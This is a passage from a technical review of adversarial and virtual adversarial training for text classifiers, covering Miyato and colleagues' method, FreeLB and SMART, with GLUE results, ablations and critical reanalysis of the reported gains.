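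In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) wrote their own implementation and confirmed the IMDB result, with errors of 7.05% for the baseline, 6.12% for adversarial training and 5.69% for virtual adversarial training. On Rotten Tomatoes, virtual adversarial training lowered the error from 17.36% to 14.26%, so the earlier failure seems to have come from the training set-up. On DBpedia the gain was very small, with errors of 0.94%, 0.92% and 0.91%, in the same order.

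### The random-noise control

Adding noise to the inputs is an old way to regularise a network, so Miyato and colleagues tested whether random perturbations would produce the same gains as adversarial ones. On IMDB, the error was 7.20% with random perturbations on labelled reviews and 6.78% with random perturbations on labelled and unlabelled reviews. Every adversarial method had a lower error than either.

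Choosing the direction of the perturbation adversarially instead of at random lowered the error by 0.99 points when training used only labelled reviews (7.20% to 6.21%) and by 0.87 points when it also used unlabelled ones (6.78% to 5.91%). Adding unlabelled reviews lowered it by 0.42 points with random perturbations and 0.30 points with adversarial ones. The choice of direction therefore mattered more than the extra text, at least for an LSTM whose pre-training had already used that text.

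Miyato and colleagues argue that random noise is weak because, in a space with many dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to the gradient and so hardly changes the loss. In 61,184 dimensions the cosine of the angle is typically about 0.004, so noise of length 5 changes the loss about as much as an adversarial perturbation of length 0.02. Yet noise on labelled and unlabelled reviews achieved about two fifths of the gain from virtual adversarial training, although the argument implies that noise of the same length should be almost useless. Sato and colleagues found a similar share, with an error of 6.44%. The control showed that the direction of the perturbation matters, but also that a good part of the improvement does not depend on choosing it adversarially. Later experiments with pre-trained models, including R3F and NEFTune, returned to random noise.

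Miyato, Maeda and colleagues conclude that virtual adversarial training helps because it smooths the model in its most sensitive direction. They tested whether its advantage could instead come from steadier training, since its perturbations vary less from step to step. On handwritten digits, they averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations at every update. Early in training, this reduced the variability to about the level of virtual adversarial training, but the results were still worse.

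### The neighbours of "good" and "bad"

Miyato and colleagues ranked the neighbours of "good" and "bad" by cosine distance after each kind of training on IMDB. The two words were close neighbours after ordinary training because pre-training on next-word prediction gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts, and "good" and "bad" can describe the same nouns.

| Training | Rank of "bad" among neighbours of "good" | Rank of "good" among neighbours of "bad" | Cosine distance |
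|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 4 | 0.361 |
| Random noise | 6 | 4 | 0.377 |
| Adversarial | 19 | 36 | 0.463 |
| Virtual adversarial | 21 | 36 | 0.464 |

They argue that adversarial training forces pairs such as "good" and "bad" apart because it prevents a small change from reversing the meaning of a sentence. The result is consistent with this explanation but covers only a handful of words. The perturbations were also too small to turn one word into the other. If "good" and "bad" have embeddings of typical length, a cosine distance of 0.361 puts them about 14 apart, while the perturbation to the entire review was limited to a radius of about 5. Training made the classifier less sensitive to steps in the direction of "bad" but did not show it the full substitution.

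Sato and colleagues looked at which words the perturbations pointed towards. In a model that detects grammatical errors, the word that best matched the perturbation of "practise" was "UNFORTUNETELY". They then restricted the perturbations to combinations of directions towards each word's ten nearest neighbours. In a positive review, the restricted perturbation of "better" pointed towards "worse". The restriction lowered the error of adversarial training from 6.12% to 6.08% on IMDB and from 15.84% to 14.24% on Rotten Tomatoes, but raised it from 0.92% to 0.99% on DBpedia.

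### Later results with unlabelled text

*Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov, 2020) combined the adversarial and virtual adversarial losses with a term that rewards confident predictions. Its LSTM had an error rate of 4.32% on IMDB, lower than the 4.51% reported for the larger BERT model fine-tuned on the same 25,000 labels (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019, *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*).

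Xie and colleagues also penalised changes in the prediction, but they replaced the perturbed embeddings with paraphrases, which they made by translating each text into French and back. A BERT model that had also trained on unlabelled IMDB reviews reached an error of 4.20% with 20 labelled reviews. A paraphrase can differ from the original in far more ways than a small perturbation allows, and it is still a text that somebody might write.

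More recent results for virtual adversarial training on BERT are mixed. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Balanced Deep Representation Distributions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on three datasets. With 100 labelled texts, it raised the F1 score on AG News from 0.839 to 0.868, but lowered it on five-star Yelp ratings from 0.344 to 0.244 and on Yahoo questions from 0.564 to 0.534. It helped slightly on all three datasets with 1,000 labels and hurt slightly on all three with 10,000. On Yelp with 100 labels, the score fell from 0.341 to 0.244 as the number of unlabelled reviews grew from zero to 20,000. This fits the explanation for Rotten Tomatoes, since penalising a model for changing its predictions does harm when most of them are wrong. However, Li and colleagues list a single radius of 5, whereas Miyato and colleagues tuned the radius for each dataset.

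## FreeLB: learning from every step of the search for a bad perturbation

Miyato and colleagues perturbed the embeddings of an LSTM with a single ascent step. FreeLB, short for "Free Large-Batch", takes two or three ascent steps while fine-tuning pre-trained networks such as BERT and RoBERTa. Zhu and colleagues designed it to improve results on ordinary test sets, not security. FreeLB updates the parameters with the average of the gradients from all the steps, whereas PGD training uses only the gradient at the end of the search.

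### What PGD training discards

K-step PGD training needs K passes to build the perturbation and one more to compute the parameter gradient at the perturbed input. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore estimate that it takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Their image network took 780 minutes to train on CIFAR-10 normally and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD.

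PGD training wastes some of this work by ignoring the parameter gradients in the first K backward passes. Each pass starts at the loss and moves back through every layer to reach the input, computing how the loss depends on each layer's output. Once it has done this for a layer, the gradient for that layer's parameters takes very little extra computation. By 2019, three methods used these parameter gradients.

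Shafahi and colleagues' method, which Zhu and colleagues call FreeAT, runs the same batch through the network m times in a row. Every backward pass gives a gradient for the parameters and one for the perturbation, and FreeAT immediately applies both. It divides the number of epochs (passes over the training data) by m, so training takes no longer than usual. With m = 8, the CIFAR-10 network trained in 785 minutes and reached 85.96% accuracy on clean images and 46.82% under a 20-step PGD attack. Seven-step PGD training gave similar results, 87.25% and 45.84%. Image researchers still use the method, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

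Zhu and colleagues object that FreeAT uses stale gradients. After the first pass, it chooses the new perturbation to raise the loss of the old parameters, and the new parameters to lower the loss at the old perturbation. The mismatch grows with the step size. However, theoretical bounds in *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020) suggest that updating both sides of a min-max problem at once, with similar learning rates, can generalise better than fully solving the inner problem each time. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on RoBERTa, FreeAT scored below PGD on all eight GLUE tasks they tried, though on some by only a few hundredths of a point.

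YOPO, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, relies on the fact that the perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the perturbation is

p · ∂f₀/∂δ,

where f₀ is the first layer and p is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. Only p requires a pass through the whole network. YOPO-m-n computes p m times and takes n cheap steps after each, holding p fixed. YOPO-5-2 therefore moves the perturbation ten times for the price of five full passes. It adds up the parameter gradients from the m rounds and updates once. On two image datasets, it matched PGD's accuracy under attack in a quarter to a fifth of the time.

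Zhu and colleagues point out that if the first layer is linear, ∂f₀/∂δ is constant, so YOPO's n low-compute steps are identical and amount to one step n times as long. With n = 1, YOPO is close to FreeLB, which has no low-compute steps but adds a random start and special treatment of dropout.

| Method | Full passes per batch | Parameter updates per batch | Parameter gradients used |
|---|---|---|---|
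| K-step PGD | K + 1 | 1 | Only the one at the final perturbation |
| FreeAT | m | m | All m, each applied at once |
| YOPO-m-n | m | 1 | The sum over m rounds |
| FreeLB | K | 1 | The average over K perturbations |

The word "free" is misleading for FreeLB. FreeAT saves time by reducing the number of epochs, but FreeLB does not reduce them, so with K = 3 it still takes about three times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this "significant overhead" in their conclusion.

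### The algorithm

Let X be the matrix of word embeddings for one text and θ the parameters. For each batch, FreeLB does the following:

1. Draw every entry of the starting perturbation δ₀ at random between −ε/√N and ε/√N, where N is the number of entries, and set the accumulated gradient g to zero.
2. Run a forward and backward pass at X + δₜ₋₁ and add 1/K of the resulting parameter gradient to g.
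3. Take the gradient with respect to the perturbation from the same backward pass, move a distance α along it, and project the result back to the radius ε if it has gone outside. This gives δₜ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K passes, then update the parameters once: θ ← θ − τg, where τ is the learning rate.

The projection uses the Frobenius norm, as in the PGD formula in the background section, so all the tokens in a text share one radius. FreeLB perturbs only the word embeddings, not the position or sentence embeddings.

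The procedure approximately solves

min over θ of E [ (1/K) Σₜ max over δₜ in Iₜ of L( f(X + δₜ; θ), y ) ], with t running from 0 to K − 1,

where Iₜ contains the perturbations that are within ε of zero and within αt of the random start. PGD training minimises the loss at one bad point near each text, whereas FreeLB minimises the average loss at K points found at different stages of the search.

This is the same as training on a virtual batch K times as large. With 32 texts and K = 3, the update averages over 96 inputs, made up of three slightly different versions of each text. To explain informally why this might help, Zhu and colleagues cite a theorem that a learning method whose predictions are invariant to T transformations can have a generalisation error up to √T times smaller. The theorem assumes invariance, which training on K perturbations encourages but cannot guarantee.

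FreeLB takes its parameter gradients at δ₀ to δ_{K−1} and never uses δ_K, so the last ascent step has no effect on training. The best settings Zhu and colleagues found for the four largest GLUE tasks have K = 2, so half of each update comes from a purely random perturbation and half from one refined by a single ascent step.

The random start is also long, typically ε/√3, or about 58% of the radius. On SST-2, where ε is 0.6 and α is 0.1, the start is about 0.35 long, and the only ascent step that affects training adds 0.1 in a direction nearly at right angles to it. If the experiments followed the published algorithm, the random part was longer than the adversarial part on six of the eight tasks, and the projection rarely changed a perturbation used in training. Random noise has little effect on the loss for its length, so the ascent steps may still have caused most of the rise in loss. Zhu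 and colleagues did not run a random-noise control, as Miyato and colleagues did, so their results don't show how much the search contributes.

### Two steps by hand

The logistic classifier from the background section shows the difference from PGD. Its weights are w = (2, −1), and the input x = (0.5, 0.2) has label +1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −(1 − p)x, where p is the probability of the correct class. This example uses K = 2 and α = 0.05, and the perturbation starts from zero instead of a random point.

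The first pass uses the unaltered input, where 1 − p is 0.310 and the weight gradient is (−0.155, −0.062). The ascent step gives δ₁ ≈ (−0.045, 0.022), so the second pass uses (0.455, 0.222). The logit there is 0.688, 1 − p is 0.334, and the weight gradient is (−0.152, −0.074). FreeLB averages the two gradients to get (−0.154, −0.068). With a learning rate of 1, the new weights are (2.154, −0.932).

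PGD takes both ascent steps, reaches a perturbation of length 0.1 and makes a third pass there. For the update, it uses only the gradient from that third pass, (−0.148, −0.088). The update lowers the worst loss within a radius of 0.1 from 0.446 to 0.417 with PGD and to 0.418 with FreeLB, which uses one fewer pass.

FreeAT would have updated the weights to (2.155, −0.938) after the first pass. This update rotates the worst direction by about three degrees, but δ₁ still points in the old direction. The error is small here, but a deep network's gradient can change direction much more between updates.

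### Reusing the dropout mask

RoBERTa's fine-tuning uses dropout, which switches off a random set of units, called the mask, in each forward pass. If each of the K passes draws a new mask, each ascent step computes the perturbation for a slightly different network from the one it is applied to in the next pass. This is the stale-gradient problem again, with the mask changing instead of the parameters. Zhu and colleagues solve it by using the same mask for all K passes on a batch.

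They tested this on three tasks with RoBERTa-large, the larger version of RoBERTa. The figures are medians over five random seeds.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB, new mask each step | FreeLB, same mask | YOPO-3-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 85.61 | 87.14 | 88.13 | 87.05 |
| CoLA | 67.57 | 69.31 | 71.12 | 70.40 |
| MRPC | 90.69 | 90.93 | 91.42 | 90.44 |

Reusing the dropout mask accounts for about two fifths of FreeLB's gain on RTE, half on CoLA and two thirds on MRPC. With a new mask at each step, FreeLB is no better than PGD, which scored 87.41, 69.67 and 90.93 on these tasks respectively. Zhu and colleagues write that they reused masks in all the other RoBERTa experiments, which would include those with PGD. Averaging the gradients therefore seems to matter no more than reusing the mask.

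The comparison with YOPO is less conclusive. For this test, Zhu and colleagues counted everything up to the end of the first transformer block as the first layer, so that the steps requiring less computation would differ from one another. They also shortened the steps to keep the total movement equal. When they used full-length steps on five other tasks, the gap nearly disappeared on some of them, with scores of 94.98 and 94.96 on QNLI and 90.61 and 90.59 on MNLI. They left a full search over settings for later work.

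### Results on GLUE

The next table gives the full comparison on the development sets, labelled examples that researchers keep out of training and use to compare settings. It includes three new tasks. In STS-B the model scores how similar two sentences are, in QNLI it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in QQP it decides whether two questions mean the same. Scores from Zhu and colleagues' own runs are medians over five seeds, with the spread in brackets. The ordinary results without a spread are the ones Liu and colleagues published for RoBERTa.

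| Task | Training examples | Ordinary | PGD | FreeAT | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 85.61 (1.7) | 87.41 (0.9) | 86.69 (15) | 88.13 (1.2) |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.69 (0.5) | 90.93 (0.2) | 90.69 (0.4) | 91.42 (0.7) |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 92.20 (0.2) | 92.43 (7) | 92.40 (0.3) | 92.67 (0.08) |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 67.57 (1.3) | 69.67 (1.2) | 68.80 (1.3) | 71.12 (0.9) |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.56 (0.3) | 96.44 (0.1) | 96.10 (0.2) | 96.79 (0.2) |
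| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.7 | 94.87 (0.2) | 94.66 (0.2) | 94.98 (0.2) |
| QQP | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.49 (0.07) | 92.48 (0.08) | 92.60 (0.03) |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.53 (0.2) | 90.02 (0.2) | 90.61 (0.1) |

The paper calls the spread a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another, but the numbers fit a standard deviation. The values of 15 and 7 are each due to one of five runs failing to converge.

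FreeLB has the highest median on every task. It gains 3.55 points over ordinary fine-tuning on CoLA and 2.52 on RTE, but only 0.2 to 0.7 on the other six. PGD gains 2.10 points on CoLA and 1.80 on RTE, so most of the improvement on these two tasks comes from adversarial training in general. The comparison may favour FreeLB, because all three adversarial methods used the step size and number of steps that the paper lists as best for FreeLB.

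The RTE development set has only 277 sentence pairs, so a gain of 2.52 points is seven more correct answers. The gain on MRPC is three more correct answers. Differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the whole gain on CoLA, but Zhu and colleagues chose the radius, step size and number of steps for each task separately, apparently on the same development sets, which tends to inflate the scores. *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training* (2021), which matched FreeLB's overall result with a related method, reports an improvement of 2.4% over RoBERTa-large on MRPC and CoLA but notes that the difference is not statistically significant on either.

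The GLUE test server is a stricter check because its correct labels are secret. Zhu and colleagues submitted one FreeLB model per task for BERT-base (the smaller BERT) and an ensemble of seven per task for RoBERTa-large.

| Task | BERT-base | BERT-base with FreeLB | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 66.4 | 70.1 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| CoLA | 52.1 | 54.5 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| MRPC (F1 / accuracy) | 88.9 / 84.8 | 88.1 / 83.5 | 92.3 / 89.8 | 93.1 / 90.8 |
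| SST-2 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| QNLI | 90.5 | 91.8 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| MNLI (matched / mismatched) | 84.6 / 83.4 | 85.7 / 84.6 | 90.8 / 90.2 | 91.1 / 90.7 |
| Overall GLUE score | 78.3 | 79.4 | 88.5 | 88.8 |

RTE and CoLA together account for about two thirds of the overall gain for BERT-base. On MRPC, which is also small, both F1 and accuracy fell. However, BERT-base gained more than a point on QNLI and on both sections of MNLI, whose test sets have thousands of examples, so the benefit was not confined to small tasks. Some of the overall gain may come from differences in software or settings, because the baseline scores are the ones Devlin and colleagues published.

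For RoBERTa, the improvement on CoLA shrank from 3.55 points on the development set to 0.2 on the test server. Averaging seven models may remove some of the errors that FreeLB would have corrected, but tuning on the development set probably explains part of the difference. The single-model gains in the first table are therefore a poor predictor of how much FreeLB improves a strong system.

Zhu and colleagues also used FreeLB to fine-tune ALBERT-xxlarge, a later model already better than RoBERTa on most of these tasks. The development score rose from 71.4 to 73.1 on CoLA and from 90.9 to 92.4 on MRPC, but only from 90.8 to 90.9 on MNLI. As before, the baseline scores came from another paper.

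### Science and common-sense questions

ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, divided into an easy and a challenge part. The model read each question with ten documents retrieved by a search system. FreeLB raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy from 84.13% to 84.81% on the easy part and from 64.44% to 65.36% on the challenge part. For this comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran the baseline themselves and tuned its settings the same way as FreeLB's.

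Their best ARC results, 85.44% and 67.75%, came from a model first trained on several other question-answering datasets. Both beat the previous best public leaderboard scores of 85.02% and 67.06%. Without a matching run that leaves out FreeLB, it is unclear how much of the lead is due to the adversarial training.

CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday questions, such as where to stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet. FreeLB raised accuracy on the development set from 77.56% to 78.81%, but the published RoBERTa result was 78.43%. On the test set, the single FreeLB model scored 72.2%, compared with 72.1% for the published RoBERTa model.

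### How far the loss rises near each example

To measure robustness, Zhu and colleagues looked for the largest increase in loss within a small radius around each development example:

ΔL_max(X, ε) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(X + δ), y ) − L( f(X), y ).

They searched with 2,000 PGD steps, using only examples that all the models classified correctly. For each example, they shrank the radius until a reference model classified the perturbed example correctly. This favours the reference model, so they ran the test twice, once with the FreeLB-trained model as the reference and once with the PGD-trained model. The table gives the median increase with the FreeLB model as the reference.

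| Training | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00051 | 0.00061 | 0.0102 |
| PGD | 0.00047 | 0.01282 | 0.0057 |
| FreeLB | 0.00030 | 0.00014 | 0.0036 |

FreeLB has the smallest median on all three tasks, and still does with PGD as the reference. Zhu and colleagues conclude that FreeLB makes the model more robust in the embedding space.

The median increase in loss is tiny, though. On RTE it is only 0.0005 even for the ordinary model, which lowers the probability of the correct class by about 0.05 percentage points. Robustness depends on the few examples where the loss rises a lot, and the median doesn't reflect them. The standard deviations in the paper's appendix are far larger than the medians, at 1.51 for the ordinary model on RTE and 0.16 for FreeLB. With PGD as the reference, FreeLB's standard deviation rises to 1.11 and PGD's falls from 1.01 to 0.18. How well each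 method handles the worst cases therefore depends heavily on which model sets the radius.

Zhu and colleagues also say that the increases in loss are consistent with the models' accuracy. This holds on RTE, but not on CoLA or MRPC. On CoLA, the PGD model's loss increased about 20 times as much as the ordinary model's, yet it scored higher (70.84 against 69.91). On MRPC, the ordinary model had the largest increase but also the highest accuracy (91.67%, against 91.17% for both adversarially trained models).

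The measurement also depends on when training stops. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT-base on SST-2 with ten-step FreeLB for 100 epochs and attacked the embeddings with ten-step PGD during training. The loss under attack quickly fell to almost zero on the training examples but kept rising on the test examples. Even on the training set, accuracy under attack dropped when the attack took more than the ten steps used in training. They conclude that the model memorises the perturbations it has seen. Stronger dropout and weight decay, two standard remedies for overfitting, did little to help. Flooding stopped the test loss from rising. It replaces the training loss J with |J − b| + b, which keeps the loss from falling below a set level b.

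The experiments in the FreeLB paper used no altered text, and substituted words may lie well outside the ball. In Zhu and Rao's test with TextFooler, FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy under attack only from 7.00% to 8.94%.

### FreeLB in 2026

Researchers still use FreeLB as a baseline, but the computation it requires is a drawback. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained classifiers to judge whether an argument is logically valid even when its conclusion is implausible. On English arguments with irrelevant premises mixed in, adding FreeLB to their smaller model raised accuracy from 97.89% to 99.47%. Replacing FreeLB and another loss term with a penalty on the KL divergence between the predictions for a simple argument and a reworded version gave the same score. They chose the penalty for their larger model because FreeLB needs several forward passes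 per input.

Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, applied FreeLB to the language model Llama 3 8B. Accuracy on clean text rose by 3 to 30 points on all four datasets, while accuracy on attacked text rose on two and fell on two. These results are weak evidence about FreeLB. A 30-point gain is far larger than any in the original FreeLB paper and suggests a weak baseline, and on one dataset the undefended model scored higher on attacked text (50.99%) than on clean text (44.00%).

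## SMART: penalising changes in the model's output

SMART is a fine-tuning method that adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss. The first grows when a tiny change to the word embeddings changes the model's output, and the second grows when the model's output on the training texts drifts from that of its recent versions. Jiang and colleagues published SMART two months after FreeLB, and like FreeLB it aims to improve results on ordinary test sets. They argue that a pre-trained network has so many parameters that it easily overfits a small fine-tuning dataset, and that the usual remedies, such as freezing some of the layers, need a lot of tuning.

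### The smoothness penalty

For n training texts with embeddings xᵢ, SMART minimises

F(θ) = L(θ) + λ R(θ), with

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of D( f(x̃ᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θ) ).

L is the ordinary loss on unaltered text, f gives the class probabilities, and λ is the weight of the penalty, which was 1, 3 or 5 in the experiments. D is the symmetrised KL divergence, D(P, Q) = KL[P‖Q] + KL[Q‖P]. For STS-B, where the output is a single score, D is the squared difference. The infinity norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of a vector, so ε limits the change to each number in the embeddings separately. Jiang and colleagues chose this norm because a limit on the overall size of the change would need different values for short and long texts.

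SMART's penalty is a symmetrised form of the one in virtual adversarial training, applied to labelled text during fine-tuning. With two classes, the divergence reduces to D = (p − q)(z − z′), where p and q are the probabilities of the positive class for the original and changed inputs, and z and z′ are the corresponding logits. The logistic classifier from the background section gives its example input a logit of 0.8. If each coordinate may change by 0.1, the logit can fall to 0.5 or rise to 1.1. The divergence is 0.0203 in the first case and 0.0181 in the second, so the penalty is the larger value, 0.0203. For an input with a logit of 4, the penalty is only 0.0018. The penalty is therefore largest for texts near the boundary between classes.

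Unlike FreeLB's search, which raises the loss on the correct label, SMART's search doesn't use the label. Suppose the correct label in the example is −1, so the classifier is wrong. A search on the label loss then moves the logit up to 1.1, which raises the loss from 1.171 to 1.387, and training on that point pushes the classifier harder towards the correct answer. SMART's penalty is still 0.0203 and only discourages sharp changes in the output around the input, so correcting the mistake depends on the ordinary loss L. SMART also always trains on the unaltered text, whereas every pass in FreeLB uses perturbed embeddings.

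### The proximal step

The second penalty limits how far each update can change the model's predictions. At step t + 1, the new parameters are

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of F(θ) + μ B(θ, θ̃ₜ), with

B(θ, θ̃ₜ) = (1/n) Σᵢ D( f(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θ̃ₜ) ).

SMART penalises changes in the model's output from one update to the next, a method Jiang and colleagues call Bregman proximal point optimisation. A standard proximal method would penalise the squared distance between the old and new parameters. In SMART, a large change to the parameters incurs no penalty if the predictions stay the same. The penalty is meant to keep what the network learned in pre-training.

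The reference model θ̃ₜ is a moving average of past parameters:

θ̃ₜ = (1 − β) θₜ + β θ̃ₜ₋₁.

β is 0.99 for the first tenth of the updates and 0.999 after that. Jiang and colleagues present the average as a way to speed up a simpler version that uses θₜ itself as the reference. With their settings, however, it is essential. They make only one parameter update per step, starting from θₜ, where B(θ, θₜ) is zero and so is its gradient. The simpler version would therefore have no effect, apart from any randomness in the network's outputs.

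The average also behaves differently on small and large tasks. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, so six epochs in batches of 32 come to roughly 470 updates. If the average starts from the pre-trained parameters, they still make up about 40% of it at the end of training. On MNLI, which takes over 70,000 updates, their share soon becomes negligible, and the reference is effectively an average of the model's parameters over the last thousand or so updates.

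### One update and a very small perturbation

For each batch, SMART does the following:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every number in the embeddings. As in virtual adversarial training, the gradient would be zero without this random start.
2. Compute the gradient of D with respect to the noisy embeddings and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
3. Move the embeddings by 0.001 times this gradient, then clip every change to between −ε and ε, where ε = 0.00001.
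4. Update the parameters once, using the ordinary loss and both penalties, with μ = 1.
5. Update the moving average.

The step in the third line is up to 100 times as long as the radius, so clipping sets nearly every coordinate with a noticeable gradient to ε or −ε. The search is in effect the single sign-based step that Goodfellow and colleagues used on images.

SMART's perturbation is much smaller than FreeLB's. A sentence of 25 tokens has 25,600 embedding coordinates in RoBERTa-large, so SMART's perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 0.0016. FreeLB's radius on SST-2 was 0.6, about 375 times as long. Every word substitution moves the embedding far beyond SMART's radius, so there is little reason to expect the perturbation alone to protect against TextFooler.

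It is less clear why such a small perturbation affects training at all. Jiang and colleagues report that results hardly changed for ε between 0.00001 and 0.0001, but that the penalty was too weak at 0.000001 and too strong at 0.001. They also found that a weight λ of 100 or more made the penalty far too strong. These observations are hard to reconcile because D grows roughly with the square of a small perturbation, so a tenfold increase in ε should act like a hundredfold increase in λ.

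Dropout may be part of the explanation. If the clean and perturbed passes use different dropout masks, their outputs differ even without a perturbation, so part of the penalty doesn't depend on ε. The published SMART algorithm does not mention masks, although Zhu and colleagues had found that they matter for FreeLB.

SMART needs three extra forward passes and three extra backward passes per update. It takes about three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and uses twice the GPU memory. More ascent steps brought only minor improvements.

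### Results on GLUE

With BERT-base, SMART raised development-set accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE. It also raised the CoLA score from 54.7 to 59.1. The next table compares SMART with FreeLB on RoBERTa-large, with the published RoBERTa scores as the baseline.

| Task | Ordinary | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 86.6 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| MRPC (accuracy) | 90.9 | 91.4 | 89.2 |
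| STS-B | 92.4 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| CoLA | 68.0 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| SST-2 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| QNLI | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| QQP (accuracy) | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| MNLI (matched) | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.1 |

Jiang and colleagues report that SMART beats FreeLB on six of eight tasks, but the count should be five. Their table compares SMART's F1 score of 92.1 on MRPC with 91.4 for FreeLB, which the FreeLB paper reports as accuracy. SMART's accuracy on MRPC is 89.2%, lower than that of both FreeLB and the ordinary RoBERTa model. SMART leads by only 0.1 points on each of STS-B and SST-2. Its gains on MNLI and QNLI are more convincing because both tasks have thousands of development examples.

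With SMART, BERT-base scored 85.6% on the matched section of MNLI and 86.0% on the mismatched section, while RoBERTa scored 91.1% and 91.3%. Jiang and colleagues take the slightly higher mismatched scores as a sign that SMART helps with text from new domains. On the test server, however, the matched score was higher, at 91.0% against 90.8%.

They also grouped MNLI examples by how much five human annotators agreed on the label. SMART improved RoBERTa in every group, with larger gains where the annotators disagreed more.

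On the GLUE leaderboard in December 2019, a single RoBERTa model with SMART scored 88.4 overall. An ensemble of ordinary RoBERTa models scored 88.5, and an ensemble of FreeLB-trained RoBERTa models scored 88.8. The single SMART model had the best published results on SST-2, MRPC and STS-B, but scored 65.1 on CoLA, compared with 67.8 for the ordinary ensemble.

A second entry, MT-DNN-SMART, took first place with 89.9. It combined SMART with multi-task learning, in which one network trains on several tasks before fine-tuning on each, and it also used data augmentation and ensembles for some tasks. T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as RoBERTa-large, came second with 89.7. T5 would have had the higher average without QNLI, where it scored 96.7% and MT-DNN-SMART scored 99.2%.

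### The starting model for RTE

The largest difference between SMART and FreeLB is on RTE. RTE and MNLI are versions of the same task, so training on MNLI first helps a model a great deal on RTE. Zhu and colleagues started from plain RoBERTa for all their development scores. They started from a model fine-tuned on MNLI only for their test-server entries on RTE, MRPC and STS-B. Jiang and colleagues do not state which model they started from for SMART's RTE score of 92.0%, so the comparison with FreeLB's 88.1% may not be like for like.

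The SMART paper's experiments with BERT-base show how much the starting model can affect the gain from SMART. On RTE, SMART raised the plain model's accuracy by 7.7 points, from 63.5% to 71.2%, while multi-task training without SMART (MT-DNN) raised it to 79.1%. Fine-tuning the published MT-DNN model with SMART increased accuracy by only about one point, to 80.2%. Using SMART in the multi-task stage as well brought it to 81.2%, about two points above MT-DNN.

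The development set is also small, so the 3.9-point gap between SMART and FreeLB is only about eleven sentence pairs. On the test server, which has 3,000 pairs, the single SMART model scored 87.9% on RTE, while FreeLB's ensemble scored 88.7%. A single model is at a disadvantage against an ensemble, but the test result doesn't support a large lead for SMART over FreeLB.

### Removing one part at a time

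Jiang and colleagues tested each part of SMART by setting its weight to zero, using BERT-base and the development sets.

| Training | RTE | MRPC (F1) | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.5 | 89.0 | 92.9 | 91.1 | 84.5 |
| SMART | 71.2 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 91.7 | 85.6 |
| SMART without the smoothness penalty | 70.8 | 90.8 | 92.8 | 91.3 | 84.8 |
| SMART without the proximal step | 71.2 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 91.6 | 85.4 |

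The SMART paper concludes that the method's two parts, the smoothness penalty and the proximal step, complement each other. On RTE, though, either part alone gives practically the whole gain. Removing the smoothness penalty, the only adversarial part of SMART, lowers the score by 0.4 points, which is one sentence pair, and removing the proximal step doesn't lower it at all. On MRPC, SMART without the smoothness penalty keeps 1.8 points of the 2.3-point gain.

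The two parts may be interchangeable on small tasks. Both penalise changes in the output with the same divergence, and any mild penalty of this kind might be enough to prevent overfitting on a few thousand examples. Alternatively, part of the gain may come from how the runs were tuned. All three versions of SMART are within half a point of one another on RTE and more than seven points above ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning results on RTE vary considerably between random seeds. The table does not include the spread over seeds, so we cannot use it to distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the gain on RTE is not evidence that adversarial perturbations are needed.

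The results differ on the larger tasks. On MNLI, the smoothness penalty accounts for 0.8 of the 1.1-point gain and the proximal step for 0.2, and the pattern on QNLI is similar. The ablation still doesn't show whether the perturbation has to be adversarial, because it removes the whole penalty rather than just the adversarial search. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues later kept the penalty but replaced the search with random noise in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020).

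### Training with very little data

Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base models on small random samples of SNLI and SciTail. The task in SciTail is to decide whether a sentence from the web supports a statement made from a science exam question. The table gives accuracy on the development sets.

| Dataset | Training examples | BERT | MT-DNN | MT-DNN-SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 549 | 52.5% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
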